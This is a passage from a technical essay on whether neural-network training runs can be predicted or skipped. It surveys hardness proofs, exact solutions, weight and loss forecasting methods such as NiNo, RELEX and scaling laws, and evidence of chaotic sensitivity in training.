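In the first row, 4 · 1 is greater than 1, so the first example changes nothing. The second example then subtracts 2. In the second row, 4 · (−1) is less than 1, so the first example adds 4 before the second subtracts 2.

Chatziafratis and colleagues build a NAND gate, which is false only when both inputs are true, from a fixed number of such examples. NAND gates can make any logic circuit, so a data set can encode one. The last examples copy the circuit's output back to its input, so each pass through the data applies the circuit once more. The circuit could, for instance, compute one step of the Game of Life on a finite board. A general way to skip ahead in this training run would then also work for the Game of Life.

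No data set can do this with a quadratic loss, because each step is then a linear operation and NAND is not linear. Chatziafratis and colleagues describe a shortcut for that case, which works even if every example has a different effect, as long as every pass uses the examples in the same order. The shortcut multiplies the matrices for one full pass and then raises the product to a high power by repeated squaring.

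For the support vector machine, they prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the first weight ever becomes positive when the data are repeated indefinitely. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no polynomial-time method, though nobody has proved it. If that is true, no method can decide this about the first weight for every data set in time polynomial in the size of the data.

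Even this would allow large savings. A circuit with n bits can go through up to 2^n states before it repeats. A method that needed only 2^(n/2) operations would still take exponential time, so it would not contradict the belief about PSPACE. For n = 60, it would replace about 10^18 passes through the circuit with about 10^9 operations.

The hardness also concerns the fine details of a run. When the loss includes a term that keeps the weights small, the weights in this construction end up close to a single best point, and standard methods find that point quickly because the loss is bowl-shaped. There is therefore a shortcut to the approximate weights, even though the exact course of the same runs is hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld's cellular automata are similarly predictable when coarse-grained.

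### Doing the steps at the same time

A developer with thousands of processors may care more about the waiting time than the total work. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but enough processors can finish in 20 rounds by adding pairs of numbers, then pairs of sums, and so on. It would be useful to know whether processors could also compute distant parts of a training run at the same time.

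Computer scientists call a problem efficiently parallel if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the size of the input. A polynomial-time problem is P-complete if an efficient parallel method for it would give one for every polynomial-time problem. Most researchers expect that no such method exists and regard P-complete problems as inherently sequential, but this is also unproved.

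Chatziafratis and colleagues show that training can encode these problems too. Finding the exact final weights is P-complete even if the classifier is trained in a single pass over its data, with a learning rate that shrinks as 1/√t at step t. This is more relevant to modern practice than the PSPACE result, which needs a huge number of passes, because many large training runs use most of their data only once.

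P-completeness still allows large parallel speedups. It would be compatible with a method that replaced T training steps with √T parallel rounds, since √T grows much faster than any power of log T. A run of a million steps would then take a thousand rounds. The developer would have the network much sooner, but this would not be a shortcut in the sense of less computation, since the total work might increase.

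### Worst cases and ordinary runs

All of these results depend on carefully chosen initial weights or data. Abbe and Sandon give their networks initial weights that already make them working computers, instead of the usual random weights. Chatziafratis and colleagues choose every training example and the order of the examples, whereas developers usually shuffle examples that they collected for other reasons. A predictor that worked on ordinary runs but failed on these would not contradict any of the theorems.

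Ordinary training also uses batches and rounded numbers. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extends the emulation to batches of any size b, but only if gradient entries are limited to the range from −1 to 1 and the rounding unit is smaller than 1/(8b). A batch of 1,000 examples needs a unit below 1/8,000, or about 13 bits of precision. With much coarser rounding, gradient descent can't learn some things that other efficient programs can learn from examples, such as the odd-or-even rule above. But it can still carry out long calculations on the averages it receives, so coarse rounding doesn't make training easy to predict.

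A hard problem can be much easier in ordinary cases than in the worst case. No known method quickly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, but Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃R-complete*, note that off-the-shelf programs find optimal solutions to many large instances. Instances that arise in practice often have structure that a program can exploit, and training runs may well have such structure too.

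To prove that ordinary training runs have no shortcut, someone would have to prove that their results are hard to predict for most data of the kind developers use. This would require a mathematical definition of such data, and nobody has one for web pages or photographs. Even such a proof would not rule out a shortcut for a particular finished run, because a program that contains the final weights can print them.

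### The best weights and the path of training

Papers on the hardness of "training" often address a different question, which is whether a given network has any weights that bring the loss on a given data set below some threshold. Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃R). This means it is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which most experts believe is harder than any NP-complete problem.

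Their proof used networks with specially chosen connections. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2023) removed that limitation in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete*, showing that the problem is just as hard for a network with two inputs, two outputs and one fully connected hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their summed input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For some data sets of whole numbers, a perfect fit requires at least one irrational weight.

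Computers can't store irrational numbers exactly, so *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) limits the weights to fractions of moderate length. The problem is then NP-complete for deep ReLU networks. It is harder for deep networks whose activation function is a polynomial such as x², where it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) showed earlier, under two unproved assumptions, that for some deep networks the problem is outside NP even if every weight must be −1, 0 or 1.

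Gradient descent doesn't solve any of these problems. It follows its update rule for a set number of steps and then stops, which may be far from the best weights. Finding the best weights can be hard even when the path is trivial. For example, if a two-layer ReLU network without output biases starts with all its weights and biases at zero, every gradient is zero and the weights never change, however hard it is to find good weights for the data. Conversely, the best weights for a support vector machine are easy to find, but the exact path towards them can be as complicated as any computation with limited memory.

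One of Doron-Arad and Mossel's results concerns a single step of the training path. They show that a computer can find the exact gradient of a ReLU network in polynomial time. With polynomial activations, even finding the sign of one gradient entry is probably intractable, because the numbers can double in length at every layer. For example, squaring the number 3 fifty times gives a number with more than 500 trillion digits. The difficulty disappears if each unit rounds its output to a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. In practice, each training step is tractable, and the total computation in a run depends on the size and number of its steps.

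### Computations built to be slow

Cryptographers have designed computations that are meant to be impossible to speed up. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one that starts with a number x, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number N, and repeats this T times. The result is the remainder of x^(2^T) after division by N. Repeated squaring was the shortcut for the one-weight network, where the exponent was T. Here the exponent is 2^T, so the T squarings already use that shortcut.

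With x = 2 and N = 77, the first ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 · 11 can skip the repeated squaring by replacing the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) · (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. In real use, N has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret. Nobody has published a general way to get the result without the factors in substantially fewer than T squarings in a row, even with many processors. The absence of such a method is assumed, not proven, and a large quantum computer would make the shortcut possible by factoring N.

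A verifiable delay function is a slow computation of this kind whose result is quick to check. Benjamin Wesolowski found such a check for repeated squaring. After seeing the claimed result, the checker picks a random prime number, say 5. Since 1,024 = 5 · 204 + 4, the person who did the squarings sends the remainder of 2^204, which is 71. The checker computes 71^5 · 2^4 and finds that its remainder is 16, which matches the claimed result. This takes a handful of multiplications however large T is (the real check uses a much larger prime). Under a further assumption, nobody can find a number that passes this check for a wrong result.

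Training looks similar, since it applies a known rule many times in a row, but it lacks most of what makes these functions useful:

- **A quick check.** The check works because a simple formula, x^(2^T), connects the start to the result. Nobody knows a comparable formula that connects a network's initial weights to its final ones.
- **Typical cases that are hard.** Cryptographers pick N and x at random and assume that almost every choice is hard. Nobody has a similar assumption for training on ordinary data that has survived years of attempts to break it.
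- **No credit for near misses.** A result of 15 instead of 16 is worthless in the example above. A network whose weights are slightly off usually works about as well, and so may a network with quite different weights.

The last of these differences matters most for shortcuts, because someone who attacks a delay function has to find one exact number, while a developer who wants to skip part of training can accept any of a huge set of good networks.

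### How far to trust an unproved assumption

Many of the arguments above rest on the belief that no fast method exists for some well-studied problem. In October 2026 two such beliefs turned out to be false. One concerned 3SUM, which asks whether three given sets of n whole numbers contain a number a from the first, b from the second and c from the third with a + b = c. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and the belief was that no method has a smaller exponent. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, describes this hypothesis as central to fine-grained complexity, the field that studies the exact exponents of running times. The other belief was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, by Chan, Vassilevska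 Williams and Xu (2022), counts both among the field's three main hypotheses.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*. They lowered the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) gave a shorter argument later that month.

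The speedup is tiny in practice. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and n would need more than 370 digits before the new exponent halved the work. Anyone relying on 3SUM being slow in practice would barely be affected. But a proof that assumed the 3SUM hypothesis to show that training has no shortcut would no longer establish its conclusion.

The beliefs about PSPACE and parallel computing are probably safer, because refuting them would take an enormous speed-up, not just a change in the fourth decimal place of an exponent. For the same reason, they rule out much less. Ruling out a method that trains networks with a tenth or a hundredth of the computation would require a far more precise assumption, and precise assumptions are the easiest to refute.

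A lower bound on the arithmetic inside a step would not prove that a training run has no shortcut either. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the work in a typical training step, so a proof that it requires at least a certain number of operations would set a minimum amount of work for running that step in the usual way, but would not show how many steps are needed. The shortcut for quadratic losses also consists of matrix multiplications, but once someone has combined the matrices for one pass, about 40 more multiplications are enough to compute the result of a million passes.

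## Which shortcuts through training are already known?

The theorems about hard training runs don't rule out shortcuts through ordinary ones, and researchers have found several related to the shortcut for quadratic losses. A few give exact results, and others give only the loss. Some take more computation than the training itself.

### Training that people can solve on paper

In the two-weight network above, whose output is u · v, the weights after fifty steps are polynomials of degree 3^50. The formula is much simpler under gradient flow, where the learning rate is so small that the steps blend into a smooth curve. If u and v start equal, their product p then rises along an S-shaped curve.

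Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed in 2013 that the same curve describes deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation functions. For a network with one hidden layer it is

p(t) = s / (1 + (s/p_0 − 1) · e^(−2sηt))

Here t counts training steps, p is how strongly the network has learned one pattern that links inputs to outputs, p_0 is its starting value, and s is the strength of that pattern in the data. In the two-weight network, s is 1. With u = v = 0.1 at the start and η = 0.01, p passes 0.5, half of s, at step 230 according to the formula and at step 231 when the steps are run one by one. Evaluating the formula takes the same amount of work for any t.

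The formula also explains why the loss of such a network often falls in stages. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn, so the network learns the strong patterns early, while the weak ones are still close to zero.

Saxe and colleagues got this result by assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, small initial weights already aligned with the patterns, and training steps that each use all the data. The lack of activation functions matters more than any of these assumptions, because layers without activation functions can only compute a linear function, however many are stacked. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) mentions a similar closed-form solution for linear transformers, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. That solution also covers only one narrow task, regression from examples in the prompt.

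A different exact solution keeps the activation functions and makes the layers infinitely wide. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found in 2018 that each weight then moves so little that the network's outputs depend on the weights linearly throughout training. With a squared-error loss and gradient flow, the outputs on the training examples are

f(t) = y + e^(−ηKt) · (f(0) − y)

where f is the list of outputs and y the list of right answers. K, the neural tangent kernel, is a table with an entry for every pair of examples. Each entry gives how much training on one example changes the output for the other. K never changes, so this is the quadratic shortcut again, with outputs in place of weights.

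The constant K also makes the solution unrealistic. A network in this regime, which researchers call lazy, only recombines the features it had at its random initialization, while ordinary networks develop new ones. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the infinite-width version of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs. It classified about 77% of the test photographs correctly, roughly six percentage points below the ordinary finite network. Solving the equation also takes a lot of computation, because K has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 examples and the work required by standard methods grows with the cube of the number of examples.

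### Averaging out the bounces

Gradient flow poorly approximates much real training, because developers use learning rates large enough to make the weights oscillate. In the one-weight network, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate and a is the curvature of the loss. If η is 0.01 and a is 201, the factor is −1.01, so the weight changes sign and grows in size by 1% at every step. The weight grows whenever a exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

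In a larger network, the sharpness S is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. When every step uses all the data, S tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. The run usually survives this, although the example suggests that it should diverge. The weights oscillate, S stays near 2/η, and the loss fluctuates but still falls over the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

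The bounces themselves keep the sharpness in check, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a forecast of the smoothed path. Suppose the weights are displaced by x from the middle of the valley, along its sharpest direction. The gradient there contains the gradient at the middle, a term proportional to x, and a smaller term, ½x² · ∇S, where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. Over many bounces x averages to zero, but x² doesn't. The bouncing therefore pushes the weights steadily towards flatter regions. For a single bouncing direction, the smoothed path follows

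dw/dt = −η · [∇L(w) + ½σ² · ∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x². Cohen and colleagues don't compute the bounces to find σ². They choose the only value that keeps S exactly at 2/η:

σ² = 2 · ⟨∇S(w), −∇L(w)⟩ / ‖∇S(w)‖²

The numerator measures how fast lowering the loss would raise the sharpness, and the denominator measures how effectively the bounces lower the sharpness. The result is called a central flow, and a general version covers bouncing in any number of directions.

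Experiments compared central flows with real training runs on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and a Mamba sequence model, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The flow's weights generally stayed close to the real ones, much closer than those of gradient flow. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the bounces. It was less accurate at high learning rates, after very large spikes and with non-smooth components such as ReLU units. It did not cover momentum or training on random batches, so it does not apply to most practical training.

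Central flows coarse-grain training in time, much as Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained their cellular automata, but they save no computation. Simulating one requires repeatedly estimating the directions in which the loss curves most sharply and how that curvature changes. This takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks and small data sets. They present the flows as a tool for understanding optimizers, and suggest averaging the weights of the real run if only the smoothed path is needed.

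Later work has improved the theory without changing this. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) replaces the central flow with three simpler equations, for the centre, direction and size of the bounces. These equations also reproduce the loss spikes that occur when the bouncing starts. Simulating them takes about three times as much computation as the gradient descent they describe, even at the least demanding setting. Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally, and *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives a mathematical derivation for losses shaped like a sharp valley.

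*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to momentum, Adam and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It also explains how the central flow differs from Regis and Chewi's own "rod flow", which treats two consecutive states as the ends of a rod. Rod flow averages out only the flip from one step to the next. The central flow also averages out the slower growth and shrinking of the bounces, leaving only the drift of the centre.

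### Different networks on the same surface

Networks with different architectures have different lists of weights that can't be compared directly, but their predictions on the same examples can be. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, with different architectures, sizes, optimizers and random initializations. They saved each run about 70 times, giving 151,407 sets of predictions. Each set is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, nine for each of the 50,000 photographs, because the probabilities of the ten classes add up to 1.

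A map with three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure of the distances between these points, and 50 dimensions preserved 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the figures were 84% and 96%. Bigger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but moved farther along it with each step. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined that path.

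Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the points describe predictions on the training photographs. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks ended up classifying those almost perfectly, so most runs had to finish in about the same place. The networks differed more on new photographs, where the median error ranged from 9.6% for a large residual network to 39.7% for a fully connected one. But the common endpoint doesn't explain why the shared path was far from the most direct route between random guessing and the right answers. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses solvable linear networks to argue that the low dimension comes from the task, which itself has few important dimensions.

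The surface is promising but not yet a usable shortcut, because Mao and colleagues had to train all the networks first to find it. The training and analysis took about 60,000 GPU hours. Knowing the surface narrows down where a new network's predictions will go, but a three-dimensional map that loses a quarter of the structure gives little information about any one photograph and none about the weights.

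### Forecasting the weights

The most direct approach is to extrapolate later weights from recorded ones. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues, 2024) improved an earlier method of this kind with a forecasting network called NiNo. Its inputs are five snapshots of a network's weights, taken 200 steps apart, and a graph of how the units connect. Its output is a forecast of later weights. The developer trains with Adam for 1,000 steps, replaces the current weights with the forecast, and continues with Adam.

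On nine small image and language tasks, NiNo reduced the number of steps needed to reach Adam's validation score by 44% to 57%, or 49% on average. Fitting a straight line to each weight's history saved 27% of the steps. The networks in these tasks had between 14,000 and 3.4 million weights, and the savings were mostly smaller for larger networks: about 40% at 7 million weights, 15% at 29 million and 30% for a different design with 111 million. Knyazev and colleagues also had to train 1,000 small networks in order to train NiNo, but only once.

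The method reaches a good network sooner, but by a different trajectory from Adam's. These figures don't measure how close the forecast weights are to the ones Adam would have reached. Adam can correct a poor forecast afterwards, and a forecast that gives better weights than Adam's own path counts as a success.

McEntire (2026), in *Leap+Verify*, tested simple extrapolation on larger language models, counting a jump as successful only if the forecast weights had a lower loss on held-out text than the current ones. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, 37% of straight-line jumps of five steps passed this test, as did 6% of jumps of 100 steps. McEntire attempted these jumps only when the model's internal activity was changing slowly enough, which excluded 64% of this model's checkpoints.

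The possible saving is therefore small. The 2,000-step runs had about 12 checkpoints each in the phase where McEntire measured these rates. Jumps of 50 steps passed 18% of the time, so one attempt at each checkpoint would skip about 110 steps, or 5.5% of the run. The computation needed for the loss checks would offset part of that saving. Every five-step jump passed McEntire's looser test, which accepts any forecast within 5% of the current loss, but leaving the weights unchanged would pass it too.

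Extrapolation works much better in a later stage of language-model training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers often continue with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found that each weight matrix moves mostly in a single direction during this stage, at a nearly constant rate. Their method, RELEX, forecasts each matrix at step T as

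W_T = W_0 + (a · T + b) · V

where W_0 is the matrix before reinforcement learning, V is the main direction of its early changes, and a and b come from fitting a line. RELEX observes the first 15–20% of the steps and then needs no more training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, for three Qwen models.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | After all 500 steps | RELEX forecast |
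|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| 4 billion weights | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| 8 billion weights | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 |

Extending a line to a later step takes no extra computation, so forecasting could save a lot of training, but the forecasts don't always stay accurate. When Wei and colleagues used the first 50 steps to forecast step 1,000 of the 8-billion-weight model, the forecast model scored 22.7%, far worse than the model before reinforcement learning. With the first 125 steps, the forecast scored 85.6%. For the 4-billion-weight model, the longer observation lowered the score of the step-1,000 forecast from 78.3% to 50.9%. Wei and colleagues have no rule for choosing in advance how many steps to observe, and recommend testing this for each family of models.

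The forecast weights also differ from the real ones by design, since RELEX discards every movement outside the main direction. Wei and colleagues think this helps because much of that movement is noise. RELEX's success shows that the model's score doesn't depend on the discarded movements, but not that anyone can predict them.

Other groups have found the same regularity. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to speed up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping most of the gain in reasoning. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports near-linear changes in models with up to 32 billion weights. Its explanation assumes the lazy regime of the infinite-width theory, which is more plausible for lightly adjusting a trained model than for training from random weights. The paper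 notes that this assumption may fail in very long runs.

### Computing all the steps at once

Unlike the methods so far, which try to skip steps, parallel-in-time methods compute every step, but on many processors at once. They start by guessing all the states of the run. Each processor then computes the gradient at one guessed state. The sums of these gradients give a better guess for every state, and the procedure repeats.

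The one-weight network's weight starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% per step, so its true value after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.3487. If the first guess for every state is 1, the next five guesses for the final state are 0, 0.45, 0.33, 0.351 and 0.3485. These five rounds take about half as long as the ten steps, but each round computes ten gradients, so the total is 50 gradients instead of 10.

Each round makes at least one more state exactly right, because a state is correct once all the states before it are. The method therefore never needs more rounds than the run has steps. If it needs that many, it saves no time and multiplies the work many times over. Long stretches are harder than short ones. For fifty steps of the same network, the guesses for the final weight swing between about −11 and 12 before they settle, and they take 15 rounds to get within 0.001 of the correct value. In a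 nonlinear network, guesses that far off could be useless, so it makes sense to process a short stretch at a time.

Newton's method gives a better correction by replacing the update rule near each guess with a linear one. Processors can then combine the linear steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, as in parallel addition. For the one-weight network, this gives the exact answer in one round because the update rule is already linear. For a network with a million weights, each linear step is a matrix with a trillion entries, so any practical version has to use a rough approximation of the matrix.

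How quickly the guesses converge depends on how errors spread. If a wrong guess at step 100 barely affects step 200, each part of the run can converge almost independently. Xavier Gonzalez and colleagues proved a version of this for general nonlinear systems in 2025. When small disturbances fade, the waiting time for T steps grows only as about (log T)², given enough processors. When disturbances grow, the correction problem becomes badly behaved and can take very many rounds. This is consistent with the P-completeness result, which concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out a fast parallel method for well-behaved runs.

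Spare processors can also compute ahead from predicted future states. McEntire took the idea for Leap+Verify from a 2014 design that does this to speed up ordinary programs. If the main processor later reaches one of the predicted states, it can jump to the stored result, which is exactly right. This suits training badly, because a run with millions of weights will almost never match a predicted state to the last digit. McEntire's test of the loss accepts a close prediction instead, so the result is no longer exact.

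### Forecasting the loss and the abilities

Developers of large language models mostly rely on much coarser forecasts. The loss of such a model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and it falls smoothly as the model and its data grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this scaling law to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

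N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For Chinchilla, their model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data in 2024 and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit has quite different constants, including 2,085 in place of 410.7, but gives 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the forecast is much more reliable than the individual constants.

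A scaling law predicts a training run's loss without using any of the run's states. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The forecast requires only the computation for the small runs, but it applies only if the large run uses a comparable training recipe.

More recent methods predict the whole loss curve. Kairong Luo and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to runs with a few learning-rate schedules and used it to forecast the curves for other schedules. Shikai Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes, each for the length that makes best use of its computation, and rescaled every curve to end at the same point. When the learning rate decreased to zero, the rescaled curves differed from each other less than curves from the same model trained with different random seeds,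 and a forecast that ignores the seed could not be much more accurate than that.

Individual abilities are harder to forecast. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used small models, which took about 1% of the computation, to predict the test scores of two language models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but off by 6.9 points on average on four others. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) re-examined published results on a wider range of tasks and found that only 39% followed a simple, predictable trend. On the others, performance got worse with scale, jumped or fluctuated.

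*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's later accuracy from its current weights. A developer who is training many models can save computation by using it to stop the weak ones early, but the method does not produce any model's future weights.

### Which "no shortcut" claim survives?

| Method | What it gives | How accurate it is | What it costs |
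|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear formula | The learning curve for each pattern | Exact for tiny learning rates | Almost nothing per step |
| Infinite-width kernel | The outputs at every step | Exact for infinite width | Grows with the cube of the number of examples |
| Central flow | Smoothed weights and loss | Close for small, smooth networks | More than the training |
| Shared surface | The region that predictions pass through | Three dimensions keep 76–84% of the structure | Many finished runs |
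| NiNo | Useful later weights | Reaches Adam's validation score | 43–85% of the steps, after training NiNo |
| RELEX | Useful later weights | Within 1.1 points at step 500, unreliable at step 1,000 | 15–20% of the reinforcement-learning steps |
| Parallel-in-time methods | All the states | Improves with every round | Less waiting, more computation |
| Scaling laws | The final loss or the loss curve | Differences between sizes can be below the noise between seeds | A set of smaller runs |
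| Forecasts of test scores | Accuracy on a task | Within 2 points on some tests, off by 6.9 on average on others | About 1% of the computation |

People can learn something about the end of a training run without carrying it out, so the broadest claim that training has no shortcuts is false. Scaling laws can be used to predict the loss of the largest models, where skipping the run saves the most computation. People can also obtain a comparably good network without all the steps, at least for the reinforcement-learning runs that Wei and colleagues studied.

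Halving the number of steps, or even dividing it by six, changes the work only by a constant factor, so these shortcuts don't rule out irreducibility in Zwirn's sense. RELEX would save more than a constant factor if its lines could be extended indefinitely, but the forecasts for step 1,000 show that they can't.

The claim about exact states also holds for the methods known so far. None of them produces the exact full state of an ordinary nonlinear network, trained on random batches, with substantially less computation than the run itself. The exact formulas leave out essential features of such networks, the forecasts give different weights from the run's, and the parallel methods do extra work. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in chaotic systems, where an observer can't predict the exact state far ahead but may still learn how likely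 the various outcomes are.

The forecasts of abilities don't refute Havlík's hypothesis either, because they generalize from other runs, which Bedau doesn't accept as a derivation.

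## Does chaos in training rule out prediction?

No known method predicts the exact weights of an ordinary training run, and chaos is an obvious possible reason. A process is chaotic if tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially while the process stays within bounds. One example is the logistic map with r = 4, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). The starting values 0.51 and 0.51000001 give results that differ by only about 0.00001 after ten rounds, but after 25 rounds the results are 0.334 and 0.663.

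The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. If they start a distance d_0 apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d_t ≈ d_0 · e^(λt)

as long as it remains small. In the logistic map the distance doubles per round on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the one-weight network whose weight shrinks by 10% per step, the distance between two runs shrinks by 10% as well, so λ is ln 0.9, or about −0.11. With many weights, the rate depends on the direction of the initial difference. Almost every small change has some component in the fastest-growing direction, so the largest exponent eventually dominates, as *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) explains.

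The exponent is strictly defined as a long-run average, but training stops after a limited number of steps, and Farid points out that the data stream and the learning-rate schedule keep changing the map. Researchers therefore measure how fast runs separate over a limited stretch of training.

### A chaotic process with a shortcut

A chaotic system can be computationally reducible. The logistic map with r = 4, for example, is chaotic but has an exact formula, x_n = sin²(2^n · arcsin √x_0).

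Predicting many rounds ahead with the formula takes many digits of the starting value, because the factor 2^n multiplies any error in the starting angle. For round 1,000 that factor is about 10^301, so we need more than 300 correct digits. An ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16, which is enough for roughly 50 rounds. Simulation needs just as many digits and has to carry them through 1,000 rounds of multiplication, while the formula needs them only for one arcsine, one multiplication and one sine. The formula is therefore still a shortcut, even though chaos adds work to both methods.

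Chaos limits weather forecasts even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can measure the temperature of the air to 300 digits. In neural network training, however, the computer stores every initial weight exactly. If the arithmetic is also fixed, running the training again gives the same network, however chaotic the training is.

A process can also lack a general shortcut without being chaotic in this sense. In the "not" gate that Chatziafratis and colleagues built from training steps, a weight of 1.001 instead of 1 becomes −0.999 instead of −1, so the error stays at 0.001. Small errors in the weights don't grow in these training runs, although predicting them is as hard as predicting any computation with limited memory.

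### One bit in one weight

The best-known evidence that training is sensitive to small changes comes from Summers and Dinneen (2021), *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs twice, with every source of randomness fixed. In the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the two runs had accuracies of 30.85% and 41.27%. By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

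Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 networks, each with a different one-bit change. On average, a pair of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test photographs. They also trained 100 networks with new random initial weights, a new data order, new random alterations of the photographs and uncontrolled rounding on the processor. A pair of those disagreed on 10.7% on average. The two averages were similarly close in most of their other tests.

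| Network and data | Disagreement after one-bit changes | Disagreement with all sources of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small recurrent language model | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Small network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.30% | 0.56% |

A minute change to one weight can change the result of training about as much as a new random start. Rounding differences between machines can have the same effect, which makes it harder to check a training record by rerunning it.

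After a one-bit change, the weights of linear models stayed close to their original path throughout training, and none of the models' answers on the test photographs changed. Adding one hidden layer made training sensitive to such changes again.

Later work found that the sensitivity is concentrated at the start of training. *The Butterfly Effect* copied a network during training, changed the copy once, and trained both with the same batches and the same random alterations. The researchers then mixed the two finished networks' weights in varying proportions. If the loss rises in between, a barrier separates the networks, meaning they ended up in different valleys of the loss. At initialization, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. After only 0.5% of the training, equally small changes had much less effect, and after half of it only very large changes produced a barrier.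 Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even combining them did not remove the sensitivity at initialization.

This seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen, who kept the first 50 of 500 passes identical and still got nearly the full variation in accuracy. But they let the randomness continue from then until the end of training, instead of making one change. They also measured accuracy, and two networks in the same valley can still differ on individual photographs. That distinction matters a lot to a forecaster, because a checkpoint from shortly after the start may largely determine the valley, at least if the later batches are known, while leaving many of the individual answers undetermined.

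### Chaos depends on the learning rate

Sensitivity to the initial weights doesn't prove that training runs separate exponentially. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, measured the separation in a network with about 50,000 weights that learned to recognize handwritten digits. They changed every initial weight by at most 10^−8 and trained on all the data at every step. At low learning rates, the runs did not separate exponentially. At a learning rate of 10, they did so for about 30 steps, after which the distance levelled off and many runs settled down. The chaos was temporary, but it lasted long enough for nearly identical networks to end with different weights.

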